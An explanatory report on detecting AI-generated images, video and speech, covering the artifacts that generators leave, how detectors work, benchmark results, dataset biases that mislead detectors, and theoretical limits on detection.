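Most speech generators first produce acoustic features, which describe how strong each frequency should be at each moment. A separate component, the vocoder, then turns these into a sound wave. The features change perhaps a hundred times a second, while the recording needs over 20,000 values a second, so the vocoder has to enlarge its input as an image decoder does.

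This makes the peaks' frequencies predictable. *Tracing Decoder Artifacts for Compact Synthetic Speech Screening* (Liu and Liu, 2026) gives the example of OpenVoice, a voice-cloning system that outputs 22,050 samples a second. It enlarges its input in four steps, by factors of 8, 8, 2 and 2. The third step therefore starts from 22,050 / (2 × 2) = 5,512.5 samples a second, and a peak may appear at 5,512.5 Hz, well within human hearing. CosyVoice2 builds its sound from short overlapping pieces, one every four samples. At 24,000 samples a second, a new piece starts 6,000 times a second, and the paper reports peaks near 6,000 and 10,000 Hz in 200 CosyVoice2 recordings taken together.

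The architecture determines where such peaks can occur. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (2026) makes the same point about music generators. Training affects how strong the peaks are and can largely suppress them. In *Upsampling artifacts in neural audio synthesis*, Pons, Pascual and colleagues (2020) could still hear tones after training, especially in silent passages and with unfamiliar sounds, but not in networks that upsampled the signal by simple interpolation.

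Vocoders can leave other traces. Many receive only the strength of each frequency and have to reconstruct its phase, the position of each wave in its cycle. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) trains a separate detector for the resulting errors. *GRIDEX* (2026) lists blurred vowels and consonants, weakened resonances and unnaturally smooth background noise. Older systems that join pieces of recorded speech may leave uneven loudness where the pieces meet, and those that generate speech from statistical models may leave unnaturally clean silences.

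Genuine speech may also have been through a vocoder, because neural codecs, which compress speech for transmission, use a neural network to rebuild the sound. Cuccovillo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Encoding Detection is Not All You Need for Synthetic Speech Detection*, passed the genuine recordings in a standard test set through several such codecs, and recent detectors did much worse with all but one of the codecs. If phone networks adopt neural codecs, these detectors could mistake ordinary calls for synthetic speech. The researchers recommend also training detectors on real speech that has been through a codec, labelled as real. They also discuss detectors that examine rhythm and intonation, which are easier to explain in court but depend on the language.

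### Detectors that learn their own evidence

Many modern detectors are neural networks that learn whatever separates labelled real and fake examples, without developers specifying a trace to look for. End-to-end training adjusts every stage of the network, from the filters applied to the raw pixels or sound samples to the final score. RawNet2, a common baseline for speech, works this way.

A detection network may learn cues that are irrelevant to whether a recording is fake. Cuccovillo and colleagues report that speech detectors often depend on the silences between words or on background noise, and that their performance dropped sharply when testers removed the silences.

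A cheaper method leaves most of the network alone. Developers take a general vision or speech model, freeze its weights and use it to turn each file into a list of numbers, f, called features. They train only a simple classifier on top. *SSAFE* (2026) uses

score = σ(w · f + b)

where w gives each feature a weight, b shifts the total, and σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. An image counts as fake if its score is at least 0.5. If the general model also understands text, w can start from its representations of phrases describing real and AI-generated images, as in *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026). But *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports that results now favour models trained on images alone, such as Meta's DINOv3.

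This simple method can nearly match specialised detectors. In *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained such a classifier on real videos and fakes from a single generator. Its average AUC across a benchmark with 31 generators was 88.5%, compared with 89.8% for the best specialised detector. They suspect that the benchmark mostly tests general understanding of video rather than the ability to find forensic traces.

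An experiment by Pandey supports this suspicion for images. Classifiers trained on generated images flagged only 15% to 25% of real photographs that had been reconstructed by a generator's encoder and decoder. Classifiers that Pandey trained on reconstructed photographs, using features from the middle layers of a frozen DINOv3 model, flagged 98% of such photographs. Those features contained the decoder's trace, but the classifiers trained on generated images relied mainly on something else.

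Users can also upload an image to a multimodal language model and ask whether it's real. According to Miyachi and Uys, models without special training for this task are less accurate than specialised detectors but can explain their answers. But the explanation may not give the actual reason for the verdict. In FOX, for example, the system described in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*, developers finish training the detector before they train the part that produces the explanation.

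### Comparing an image with its reconstruction

Reconstruction-error methods, such as AEROBLADE, pass an image through a generator's autoencoder and measure how much the image changes. The autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses the image, and a decoder, which restores it. An image from Stable Diffusion has already come out of Stable Diffusion's decoder, so passing it through the same autoencoder barely alters it. A photograph usually changes more, so a small change suggests that the image is synthetic.

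The method needs no training on fakes, but it depends heavily on having the right decoder. In one of Pandey's tests, the method caught 94% to 100% of a generator's images at a 5% false positive rate when it used the exact decoder, and 7% to 42% when it used nearly identical versions. A generator that works directly on pixels has no such decoder, so there may be nothing to match. Methods that compare pixels also flag blurred photographs as fake, because these photographs have little detail to lose and so change little. Pandey avoided this by comparing the features of the two images instead.

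### TwinD, a detector for pasted and fully generated faces

TwinD, which Yermakov and colleagues published in November 2026, is designed to detect both blending and decoder traces. Much of its training data consists of "twins", fakes that the researchers made from real video frames:

- A reconstruction twin is a frame that has been through the autoencoder of CogVideoX, a video generator. The researchers put the original pixels back in a random part of it, up to 90% of the frame, so that the detector learns to find traces that cover only a small area.
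- A blob twin contains no generated material. The researchers change the contrast, colour and sharpness of a copy of the frame, then blend the copy with the original through a soft round mask.

TwinD is also trained on conventional deepfakes from FaceForensics++, an older dataset of manipulated faces. Each fake is paired in training with the real frame it came from, and both receive the same random blurring, compression and other changes. The manipulation is the only consistent difference between the two, so the detector is less likely to learn irrelevant cues. TwinD is a general vision model from Meta with about 2% of its parameters adjusted in training.

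The two kinds of twin help the detector catch different kinds of fake. A version trained only on blob twins had an AUC of 97% on blended faces but 73% on fully generated frames. Training only on reconstruction twins gave 65% and 91%, and training on both kinds, without conventional deepfakes, gave 96% and 95%.

One decoder is enough for TwinD, which learns from thousands of examples and seems to pick up features that many decoders share. Pandey found that the exact decoder matters a lot, but those figures come from a score with no training. The choice of decoder still affects TwinD. Replacing CogVideoX's autoencoder with another raised AUC by almost 8 points on one generator and lowered it by 27.5 on another.

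TwinD crops the face from up to 32 frames of a video, scores each frame separately and averages the scores, so it can't use flicker, lip movements or sound. It isn't meant for pictures without a face. Noise and downscaling weaken it, probably because they hide the traces the decoder leaves.

### From an image file to a commercial score

BitMind, whose test results appeared earlier, has published the structure of its product. Miyachi and Uys describe separate models for images, audio, general video and videos of people. The model for videos of people adds a network that analyses motion and another that analyses frequencies. This model normally samples about 16 frames, so it could miss a brief manipulation between them. A slower mode covers the whole clip.

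Suppose a customer submits a generated portrait, 1,536 pixels wide and high. The system first resizes or crops it to 384 by 384 pixels. Resizing would shrink it by a factor of four, so a pattern that repeated every four pixels would disappear before any detector examined it. Four networks then process the image, each at its own resolution. Each produces one value for "real" and one for "fake", and only the difference between them affects the final score. With invented differences, the calculation looks like this:

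| Network | Fake value minus real value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 4 | 1/6 | 0.67 |
| EVA | 2 | 1/6 | 0.33 |
| CLIP | −1 | 1/3 | −0.33 |
| DINOv3 | 2 | 1/3 | 0.67 |

The contributions add up to 1.33, and the formula 1 / (1 + e^−1.33) converts this to a score of 79%. CLIP scored the portrait as more likely real, but the other three networks outweighed it. The weights are fixed, and no network is assigned a particular trace to find. BitMind chose networks with different designs and training, hoping they would make different mistakes, which averaging would reduce.

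BitMind doesn't adjust its scores to match how often images with a given score turn out to be fake, so the portrait's score of 79% doesn't mean it has a 79% chance of being fake. Miyachi and Uys found that the scores differ substantially from the actual rate of fakes on heavily altered or recompressed images.

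## How accurate are image and video detectors on material in circulation?

By the time someone wants to check an image or video, a platform has usually compressed it, and other users may have cropped it or added text. Academic test sets contain much less compressed or edited material. Researchers usually make the fakes with a few known generators, and many detectors have AUCs above 95% on these test sets. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, March 2025) reported how far those scores fell on deepfakes that people had encountered online.

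### Suspicious media from 2024

Their collection has 1,975 images and 45 hours of video from 88 websites. Most of it came from users of TrueMedia.org, a free checking service popular with journalists, and from posts on X that other users had flagged as possibly manipulated. These items had already made somebody suspicious, which probably makes the real ones harder to identify as real than ordinary photographs and videos. The researchers kept only items with realistic faces and excluded those they couldn't confidently label.

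They ran three free video detectors and three free image detectors on the collection, and also on the data that each detector's developers had originally used:

| Detector | Medium | AUC on original test data | AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | Video | 96% | 63% |
| FTCN | Video | 87% | 50% |
| Styleflow | Video | 95% | 51% |
| UFD | Images | 94% | 56% |
| DistilDIRE | Images | 99% | 52% |
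| NPR | Images | 98% | 53% |

The paper's best-known figures are relative falls in AUC of 50% for video and 45% for images. The image detectors' average AUC dropped from 97% to 54%, which is 43 points, or a relative fall of about 45%. The video detectors' average dropped from 93% to 55%, a relative fall of 41%, so the 50% figure doesn't follow from the paper's table.

Both percentages understate the loss, because random guessing already gives an AUC of 50%. The image detectors fell from 47 points above that level to 4 points above it. UFD caught nearly all the fake images, but only because it flagged almost every image as fake, including 99% of the real ones.

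Commercial tools did much better. Chandra and colleagues tested eight image models and six video models as available in December 2024. Their contracts prevented them from attaching names to the results. They tested all the models on part of the collection, then ran the three best of each type on all of it.

The image tool with the highest AUC (90%) had an accuracy of 82%, compared with 61% for a program that always answers "fake". It caught 71% of the fakes, and 99% of the images it flagged were fake. Given the numbers of real and fake images, this implies that it flagged about 1% of the real ones. Another image tool, listed in a supplementary table, had a higher accuracy (86%) but a slightly lower AUC. It caught 79% of the fakes and flagged about 4% of the real images.

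The tools did worse on video, where the best one had an accuracy of 78% and an AUC of 79%. It caught 77% of the fakes but flagged about 21% of the real videos, by the same calculation. The next two tools had accuracies of 66% and 59%, compared with 53% for always answering "real". If 1% of the checked items were fake, about 40% of the items flagged by the best image tool would be fake, compared with less than 4% for the best video tool.

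The companies' advantage may come mostly from newer training data. When the researchers retrained GenConViT on 60% of the collection, its accuracy on the remaining videos was 75%, close to that of the best commercial tool.

### How the tools compare with forensic analysts

None of the commercial tools reached an accuracy of 90%, which Chandra and colleagues consider a lower bound for trained analysts. They didn't measure analysts' accuracy directly, but the head of the labelling team checked a sample of the other labellers' work and disagreed with 9% of the image labels and 6.6% of the video labels. Most of these disagreements were about whether an item could be labelled at all. One person said "real" and the other "fake" for 2.1% of the videos and none of the images.

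Two analysts who follow the same guide can make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove that their labels are accurate. The whole test also used those labels as the correct answers, so it can't show where the analysts were wrong.

The analysts also had more information. They used reverse image search to look for the original, read fact-checks, and compared short clips with the full recordings, while the detectors received only the file. The gap between 82% and 90% is therefore weak evidence that people are better at spotting traces of synthesis, but it suggests that someone with time to trace a file's source can do better than a detector alone.

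### Political deepfakes

In *Fit for Purpose?* (October 2025), Lin, Lin and colleagues tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political incidents since 2018. They used every tool as an ordinary customer would, without retraining it or adjusting its threshold.

The twelve academic detectors had AUCs of at most 75% on images and 74% on videos. Three detectors from a US government research programme did worse, with AUCs of at most 57% on images and 66% on videos. One of these, built to recognise an older type of generator, classified 99% of the fake images as real.

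Four of the nine paid image tools ranked the images well but still accepted many fakes at their default thresholds:

| Tool | AUC on images | Fake images accepted as real |
|---|---|---|
| Is It AI | 96% | 12% |
| Reality Defender | 96% | 6% |
| AI or Not | 95% | 12% |
| Hive | 94% | 19% |

The other paid tools were much weaker. Three accepted between 44% and 59% of the fakes as real. Incode had the second-highest accuracy, 91%, but an AUC of only 53%. Its accuracy was high because nearly all the images were fake and it labeled nearly all images as fake.

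On video, Hive had the highest AUC of the three paid tools, 78%, but classified 66% of the fakes as real. The paper's discussion wrongly describes this rate as the share of real videos flagged as fake. All three tools were less accurate than a program that labels every video "fake".

GPT-5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, had the highest AUCs in the study, at 97% on images and 85% on videos. It still classified 18% of the fake images and 37% of the fake videos as real. A model like this may flag a fake because it matches a famous hoax or shows an event that never happened, without detecting any trace of synthesis. That would help with political fakes that journalists have already written about, but not with a forged picture of a company's finance director.

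These figures are an imperfect measure of detector accuracy because the collection includes memes and simple edits made without AI, and the researchers labelled mixed items by their overall message. A detector could therefore be marked wrong for finding no synthesis in a misleading item that contained none.

There are also too few real images to estimate a useful false positive rate. The paper reports 18, but a model that called every image fake had an accuracy of 86.2%, which implies 32 real images. If there were 32, the four tools in the table each flagged between zero and four of them as fake.

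### Thirty-six systems on 100 images

In July 2026, Deshmukh and colleagues published a test that covers more kinds of tools but uses only 79 fake and 21 real images. The median AUC was 90% for five commercial services, 63% for seven general-purpose models that can read images, and 57% for 24 free detectors. But the free detector DRCT, from a 2024 research paper, had an AUC of 87%, higher than any of the general-purpose models.

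Neural Defend, a commercial service, came first by a wide margin, with an AUC of 98%. It caught 77 of the 78 fakes on which it gave a verdict and flagged 3 of the 21 real images as fake. Reality Defender caught 66 of the 79 fakes and flagged 2 real images. The other three services, described earlier, raised no false alarms but missed at least 65% of the fakes.

A set this small can still show large differences. Neural Defend's recall was almost certainly above 90% on images like these, and most of the free detectors were far below that. But the set is too small to rank tools with similar results, such as TruthScan and Hive, which differed by only four fakes.

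The false positive rates are also very uncertain because they are based on only 21 real images. Neural Defend's rate is 14%, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 36%.

The images are also unusually small, with 78 of the 100 measuring at most 256 pixels on their longer side. An organisation that receives full-size photographs might get quite different results.

Two of the services, Hive and Reality Defender, also appeared in the test of political deepfakes ten months earlier, which gives a rough idea of how much results depend on the material. Hive's AUC was 94% on the political images and 90% here, but the share of fakes it missed rose from 19% to 70%. Reality Defender's AUC fell from 96% to 89%, and its miss rate rose from 6% to 16%. The services may have changed between the tests, so the images may not explain the whole difference. Still, a miss rate from one collection is evidently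 a poor guide to the miss rate on another, even for a tool with a high AUC on both.

### Video from current generators

Collections of circulating media are always somewhat out of date, because people have to find and label each item. Two tests from 2026 avoid this delay by using newly generated videos. These videos never circulated, so the tests measure how well detectors would perform if similar videos circulated.

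In August 2026, Liang and colleagues published RA-Bench, the test mentioned earlier that uses videos of wars, disasters and other crises. It has 1,830 real clips and 16,056 generated ones. Each generated clip starts from the first frame of a real clip and continues it differently, as a forger might do with a news photograph. The researchers saved all the clips in the same video format and removed the sound, so that detectors couldn't rely on differences in either.

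The seven purpose-built detectors had an average AUC of 51%. With each detector's threshold set to flag 5% of the real clips, the detectors caught an average of 2.8% to 7.5% of the generated clips, depending on the generator. Flagging clips at random would have caught 5%. The best single result was 25%, by ForgeLens on clips from a version of the open generator Wan 2.2.

The detectors' results on a public dataset didn't help predict which would do best on the crisis videos. UnivFD fell from second of six to last, and NPR rose from last to third.

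General-purpose models were somewhat better than guessing. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a balanced accuracy of 63%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of real clips identified as real, so guessing gives 50%. Gemini's score ranged from 54% on clips from Seedance 2.0, a commercial generator, to 75% on clips from LTX, an open one.

Liang and colleagues also tested two models of this kind that other teams had fine-tuned to detect generated video. Across five configurations, the models caught 46% of the fakes on average. After the researchers simulated the effects of sharing the videos on social media, the models caught 1.4%.

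These are poor results, but the seven purpose-built detectors are all research models, and some are several years old. The test doesn't show how a current commercial video service would perform.

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors in September 2026 on a narrower kind of video, in which one person speaks to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. This is closer to what a company might receive from someone posing as an executive. The dataset has 271 real clips and 2,420 generated ones from seven recent generators, all silent and five seconds long.

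The researchers compared nine detectors on DF26 and on Celeb-DF++, a 2025 collection of face swaps and animated faces. The average AUC fell from 84% to 56%. Here are the best and worst detectors on DF26, along with the two that had done best on the older collection:

| Detector | AUC on Celeb-DF++ | AUC on DF26 |
|---|---|---|
| DFD-FCG | 94% | 50% |
| PwTF-DVD | 92% | 63% |
| GenD-PE | 90% | 70% |
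| Effort | 79% | 44% |

Even GenD-PE had an equal error rate of 36%. Its AUC varied widely by generator, from 59% on one set of Wan 2.2 clips to 88% on Wan 2.6 clips.

All nine detectors were trained on FaceForensics++, which dates from 2019, so their training data included no fully generated videos. Retraining GenD-PE on clips from a single recent generator raised its average AUC on the other two types of scene from 76% to 82%. Retraining it on clips from a different generator instead lowered the average to 72%.

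### What viewers notice

People without forensic training were no more reliable. Shykula and colleagues showed short clips to volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, in 232 sessions. The volunteers recognised 53% of the DF26 fakes and wrongly called 24% of the real clips fake. On the older Celeb-DF++, they recognised 75% of the fakes with about the same rate of false alarms, so the difference comes from better fakes rather than more trusting viewers.

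In the study by Liang and colleagues, reviewers recognised 69% of the clips from open generators but 53% of those from commercial ones. They recognised 41% of the clips from Seedance 2.0.

Detectors can sometimes find traces that people can't see. The volunteers labeled 25% of the clips that LTX 2.3 had made from a real first frame as fake, compared with 24% of real videos. Three of the detectors had AUCs between 80% and 84% on the LTX 2.3 clips.

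However, the volunteers recognised 77% of the clips from Grok Imagine, while eight of the nine detectors had AUCs below 50% on them, meaning they tended to score the fakes as more real than the real videos. People and detectors can therefore make different mistakes, which is a reason to use both, though neither study tested the combination.

### Better results from developers' own tests

The strongest evidence that detectors can keep up with new generators comes from TwinD, which detects pasted and fully generated faces. In November 2026, Yermakov and colleagues tested it on five datasets of fully generated faces that they hadn't used for training. Its AUC averaged 95.6%, and the lowest was 93.7%. No earlier face detector in their comparison averaged more than 78%. On DF26 alone, TwinD had an AUC of 95.8%.

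If these results hold up, the near-chance scores on DF26 reflect how older detectors were trained more than any lack of traces in new videos. The same comparison also supports this because LTD-UFD, an existing detector for AI-generated images in general, had an AUC of 88% on DF26, well above all nine detectors in the original test. However, its AUC was only 31% on OmniFake, another of the five datasets, so its success on DF26 didn't carry over, while TwinD's did.

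TwinD's developers ran the test themselves, and two of them also helped create DF26. They compared alternative versions of TwinD on the same datasets, which may make the final average a little too high. TwinD also needs a face, so it wouldn't help with most videos of floods or explosions. The 95.6% is an AUC, so it doesn't show what share of fakes TwinD catches at a fixed false positive rate.

BitMind keeps retraining its system on new generators and has published its recall at a fixed false positive rate. Miyachi and Uys report AUCs for the system on the 2024 collection that are only slightly higher than those of the best commercial tools in December 2024. At a 1% false positive rate, the system caught 58% of the fake images, while the best image tool from 2024 caught 71% at about the same false positive rate. BitMind also ran its own test, so it had the chance to show the system at its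 best.

The table below gives AUCs for all these tests. "Typical" is an average or median for the group of tools named. I/V marks separate results for images and video. The last two rows are results from developers' tests of their own products.

| Test | Date | Material | Best AUC | Typical AUC | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chandra and colleagues | March 2025 | 1,975 images and 45 hours of video in circulation | I 90%, V 79% (commercial) | I 54%, V 55% (free detectors) | I about 1%, V about 21% for the best tools, calculated from precision and recall |
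| Lin and colleagues | October 2025 | 232 political images and 173 videos in circulation | I 97%, V 85% (GPT-5) | I 66%, V 67% (academic detectors) | Too few real items to estimate |
| Deshmukh and colleagues | July 2026 | 100 difficult images | 98% (Neural Defend) | 90% (commercial), 57% (free detectors) | 14% for Neural Defend (3 of 21) |
| Liang and colleagues | August 2026 | 17,886 real and newly generated crisis videos | 61% (ForgeLens) | 51% (seven research detectors) | Set at 5%, with 2.8% to 7.5% of fakes caught on average |
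| Shykula and colleagues | September 2026 | 2,691 real and newly generated videos of people speaking | 70% (GenD-PE) | 56% (nine research detectors) | 36% for GenD-PE, with 64% of fakes caught |
| Yermakov and colleagues | November 2026 | Five datasets of fully generated faces | 96% (TwinD) | At most 78% (earlier face detectors) | AUC only |
| Miyachi and Uys | 2026 | The 2024 collection of Chandra and colleagues | I 92%, V 82% (BitMind) | One system only | Set at 1%, with I 58% and V 24% of fakes caught |

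## Why does accuracy fall when a new generator appears?

A detector can stop working even if nobody changes it, because a new generator changes the fakes that the detector receives. A toy model illustrates how large the effect can be.

Suppose a detector's scores for real items follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The vendor sets the threshold at 1.645, which 5% of real items exceed. Scores for fakes have the same spread, but their mean is 3 for an old generator and 0.5 for a new one.

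| | Old generator | New generator |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 98% | 64% |
| Recall at the vendor's threshold | 91% | 13% |
| False positive rate at that threshold | 5% | 5% |
| False positive rate needed to catch 91% of fakes | 5% | 80% |

The detector misses 87% of the new generator's fakes. The user gets no warning, because missed fakes trigger no alert and the detector flags as many real items as before. Lowering the threshold doesn't help much, since catching 91% of the new fakes would mean flagging 80% of the real items. The detector would have to score the new fakes differently, and it doesn't for several reasons.

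### Traces the detector never learned

Generators leave different traces in their images, and a detector trained on one generator may learn only that generator's traces. *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (Ojha, Li and Lee, 2023) tested a classifier trained on 360,000 photographs and 360,000 images from ProGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is an older type of generator. The classifier caught 63% of the fakes from CycleGAN and 59% of those from GauGAN, which are also GANs. It caught only 3% to 5% of the fakes from DALL-E and from two diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise.

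The researchers then averaged the frequency spectra of images from several generators. The GAN images had a distinct repeating pattern, but the diffusion images didn't. The classifier had probably learned to detect this pattern, so it had nothing to find in the diffusion images.

Face detectors have a similar problem with fakes that contain no pasted-in face. The earlier face detectors tested by Yermakov and colleagues had average AUCs of up to 96% on blended faces, but no more than 78% on fully generated ones.

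Even a detector with very broad training can be less accurate on some generators. Miyachi and Uys report that BitMind's image detector had an AUC of at least 99.9% on 18 of 21 generators, but 85.6% on one called Hourglass. Hourglass produces pixels directly, so its images lack the decoder traces that most current generators leave. This can explain at most part of the lower score, because the detector performed well on two GANs that also lack such a decoder. Miyachi and Uys suggest that the number of images of each type in the recent training data also matters.

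### Accidents of the training data

A detector may also learn differences between real and fake files that have nothing to do with synthesis. GenImage, a large public collection that many researchers use for training and testing, stores its real photographs as JPEG files and its generated images as PNG files. JPEG compression leaves marks in the picture that PNG compression doesn't. A detector can therefore do well on GenImage by labelling images with JPEG marks as real.

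*Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) showed that detectors treat JPEG compression as evidence that an image is real. When the researchers compressed generated images, the detectors began to call them real. Compression might have destroyed the traces of synthesis, so the researchers also tested a detector on real photographs that had never been compressed. It recognised 80% of them as real, rising to 95% after light JPEG compression and 100% after heavy compression. Real photographs have no traces of synthesis to destroy, so the detector must have been responding to compression itself. This is a serious weakness in practice because social media platforms routinely compress uploaded fakes.

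Image size is another accidental difference between generated images and real photographs. Each generator in GenImage produces images of one fixed size, while the photographs vary. The detectors resize every image to 224 by 224 pixels, which leaves stronger or weaker marks depending on the original size. A detector trained on 128-pixel images from BigGAN recognised most real photographs but did worse on very small ones.

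Grommelt and colleagues then retrained two detectors on real and generated images with the same compression and similar sizes. Average accuracy across the eight generators rose from 72% to 83% for one detector and from 74% to 86% for the other, even though the new training set had less than a quarter as many images. But accuracy fell by about 7 points for detectors trained on Stable Diffusion and tested on Wukong, whose images are the same size as Stable Diffusion's, so part of the earlier success on Wukong had evidently come from image size. A high score on the original GenImage, such as BitMind's AUC of 99.99%, is therefore weak evidence that a detector recognises signs of synthesis.

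These accidents also make it harder to explain why a detector fails. In one collection used in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, all the real images had one set of JPEG compression settings and all the fakes had another, so a program could separate them without reading any pixels. When the detectors did much worse on a second collection, the cause could have been the unfamiliar images or the loss of this cue. The paper says its data can't distinguish between the two.

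Video collections have similar flaws. *File Size as a Potential Dataset Bias in Audio-Visual Deepfake Data* (2026) found that file size was strongly associated with the real or fake label in a large detection challenge. *Where the Real Clips Came From* (2026) lists other cases, including silence at the start of recordings. It also cites a study in which three of four motion-based detectors fell to chance level after researchers rebalanced the test set.

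One such accident could make a real person who is listening on a video call look more suspicious than one who is speaking. *When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026) found that detectors give the same real person a higher fake score when their mouth moves less. It traced this to FaceForensics++, the 2019 training set, in which several forgery methods reduce mouth movement and few real people keep their mouths still. The dataset's test videos have the same imbalance, so a standard test doesn't reveal the problem. Correcting the scores for mouth movement helped with new people from the same dataset but not reliably with other datasets.

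### "Real" as the default answer

On diffusion images and real images, the classifier that Ojha and colleagues tested labelled nearly everything as real. It recognised over 99% of the real images but caught almost none of the diffusion images. The researchers argue that it is much easier for a network to learn one pattern that marks its training fakes than to learn all the ways an image can be real. "Real" then becomes what they call a "sink class" for any image without that pattern. In a plot of the classifier's internal features, the ProGAN images formed a tight cluster, while the diffusion images were mixed in with the photographs.

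*Attribution-Guided Multimodal Deepfake Detection via Cross-Modal Forensic Fingerprints* (2026) found the same imbalance in video. Its detector correctly classified more than 92% of real videos in all but one test on new datasets, but did poorly on fakes from unseen generators. The sink-class explanation seems more likely than the paper's suggestion that the detector had learned what authentic video looks like, because such a detector should have rejected many of the unfamiliar fakes.

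The clearest measurement of the effect over time is in the Alan Turing Institute's *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* (Richings, Leblanc and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a detector on the first version of DeepSpeak, a collection of real and fake videos of people talking to webcams, and tested it on the second version, which shows different people and includes fakes made with newer tools. They put the gap between the two versions at six months.

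| Trained on | Tested on | AUC | Fakes caught | Real videos wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older version | Older version | 99.7% | 98.7% | 2.7% |
| Older version | Newer version | 90.2% | 64.2% | 4.2% |
| Newer version | Newer version | 99.8% | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Newer version | Older version | 94.5% | 97.8% | 24.2% |

On the newer videos, the older detector missed more than a third of the fakes but raised only slightly more false alarms. An organisation that tracked only false alarms would hardly have noticed the change.

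In the last row, the newer detector caught nearly all the older fakes but wrongly flagged almost a quarter of the older real videos. So real material from an unfamiliar collection can cause false alarms, just as fakes without familiar traces cause misses.

### Benchmarks that general features can nearly solve

Public benchmarks may not reveal these weaknesses. In June 2026, Pagon and colleagues audited three benchmarks and argued that high scores largely reflect something other than forensic skill. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers on frozen general features. If a probe does nearly as well as a specialised detector, a high score requires little forensic skill.

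The probe came within 1.3 points of the best detector on the video benchmark. On a benchmark of manipulated faces, its AUC was 79.7%, compared with 83.0% for the best specialised detector and between 67.5% and 72.3% for the other seven.

The researchers in the audit also measured how far each generator's output lay from the real training items and from the fake ones, using the general model's features. Generators closer to the training fakes tended to be easier to detect. In the video test, the probe had an AUC of almost 100% on clips from SEINE but 63% on clips from Wan. An average over 31 generators can therefore hide total failure on a few, because some of the others nearly repeat the training data.

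The audit doesn't prove that specialised detectors lack forensic ability. A general model's features may contain real traces of synthesis, such as the decoder traces Pandey found in the middle layers of DINOv3. The probe's scores are also slightly inflated, because the researchers report whichever of many layers did best on the test data. They sensibly suggest that anyone building a benchmark should run a probe first, then judge specialised detectors on the generators where the probe fails.

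### Is there a limit to what any detector can do?

All these problems are faults of particular detectors or datasets. A more pessimistic argument is that generators will eventually become so good that no detector can work. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan et al., 2023) proves a bound that supports this argument. The paper is about text, but the proof holds for any two distributions, so it also covers images, video and sound.

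The bound depends on the total variation distance (TV) between real and generated output. TV is the largest gap that any detection rule could achieve between the share of generated items it flags and the share of real items it flags. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

It follows that recall can never exceed the false positive rate plus TV. Recall also can't exceed 100%. The area under the highest curve that respects both limits gives the bound:

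AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of real and fake content is 0.2, the best possible AUC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. For a detector to catch 90% of fakes at a 1% false positive rate, the TV must be at least 0.89.

In the toy model, the TV between the scores of real items and those of the new fakes is about 0.2, which limits the AUC to 68%, close to the actual 64%. But this TV describes only one detector's scores. The TV between the items themselves is at least as large, and may be much larger because the detector may ignore traces that distinguish the fakes from real items. A low AUC for one detector therefore doesn't show that a new generator's output is undetectable.

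The pessimistic argument also assumes that TV shrinks as generators improve. Sadasivan and colleagues found some support for this. Their TV estimates fell as models grew, both in a simple artificial language and in text from GPT-2 models. But they acknowledge that the true TV is extremely difficult to estimate from limited samples.

Fakes that look real to people can still have a large TV, because TV includes every statistical difference, visible or not. The formula also gives the minimum TV for a measured AUC. When Richings and colleagues trained a detector on the newer fakes, it reached an AUC of 99.8%, which implies a TV of at least 0.94. TwinD's AUC of 95.8% on DF26 implies a TV of at least 0.71, even though volunteers recognised only 53% of the fakes in that collection. Quirks of the datasets may account for some of this distance, but they seem unlikely to explain all of it.

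Liang and colleagues also generated crisis videos from text alone, without a real first frame. The seven purpose-built detectors had an average AUC of 33% on these videos. An AUC that far below 50% is another sign that differences remain, because it means the scores did differ between real and generated clips, but the detectors tended to rate the real ones as more likely to be generated.

Another reply is that a detector may have more than one item to examine. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves that, if the two distributions differ at all, TV approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of independent samples grows. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) also argues that the bound is too pessimistic because it ignores the number and length of the samples.

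In the toy model, averaging the scores of 10 independent items from the new generator raises AUC from 64% to 87% and recall from 13% to 47%. With 36 items, the detector does as well as it did on a single item from the old generator. This could help a platform checking an account with hundreds of pictures. It helps much less with a single video call, because the frames all come from the same person, camera and generator, so they aren't independent.

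The bound therefore allows much better detectors, at least for now. Richings and colleagues warn that their approach assumes fakes will continue to contain features a machine can learn, which may stop being true.

### Better training data and general features

The most obvious remedy is to train on more kinds of fakes. Yan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to FaceForensics++, a narrow and outdated dataset. Their own dataset, DF40, covers 40 forgery techniques, ten times as many. A broader dataset probably helps, but it can only include techniques that already exist.

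Another approach is to match real and fake training images in everything except synthesis. In *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*, Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2024) used a diffusion model to create each fake from a real image. The two images have the same content, so a detector can't separate them by subject. The researchers also took care to avoid differences in format.

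Their detector, B-Free, was the best general image detector in Yermakov and colleagues' tests on fully generated faces, but its AUC averaged only 73.8% and ranged from 49% to 92% across the five datasets. TwinD, which also trains on matched pairs but of faces, averaged 95.6%. Matching removes misleading cues, but the detector still has to train on material similar to what it will check.

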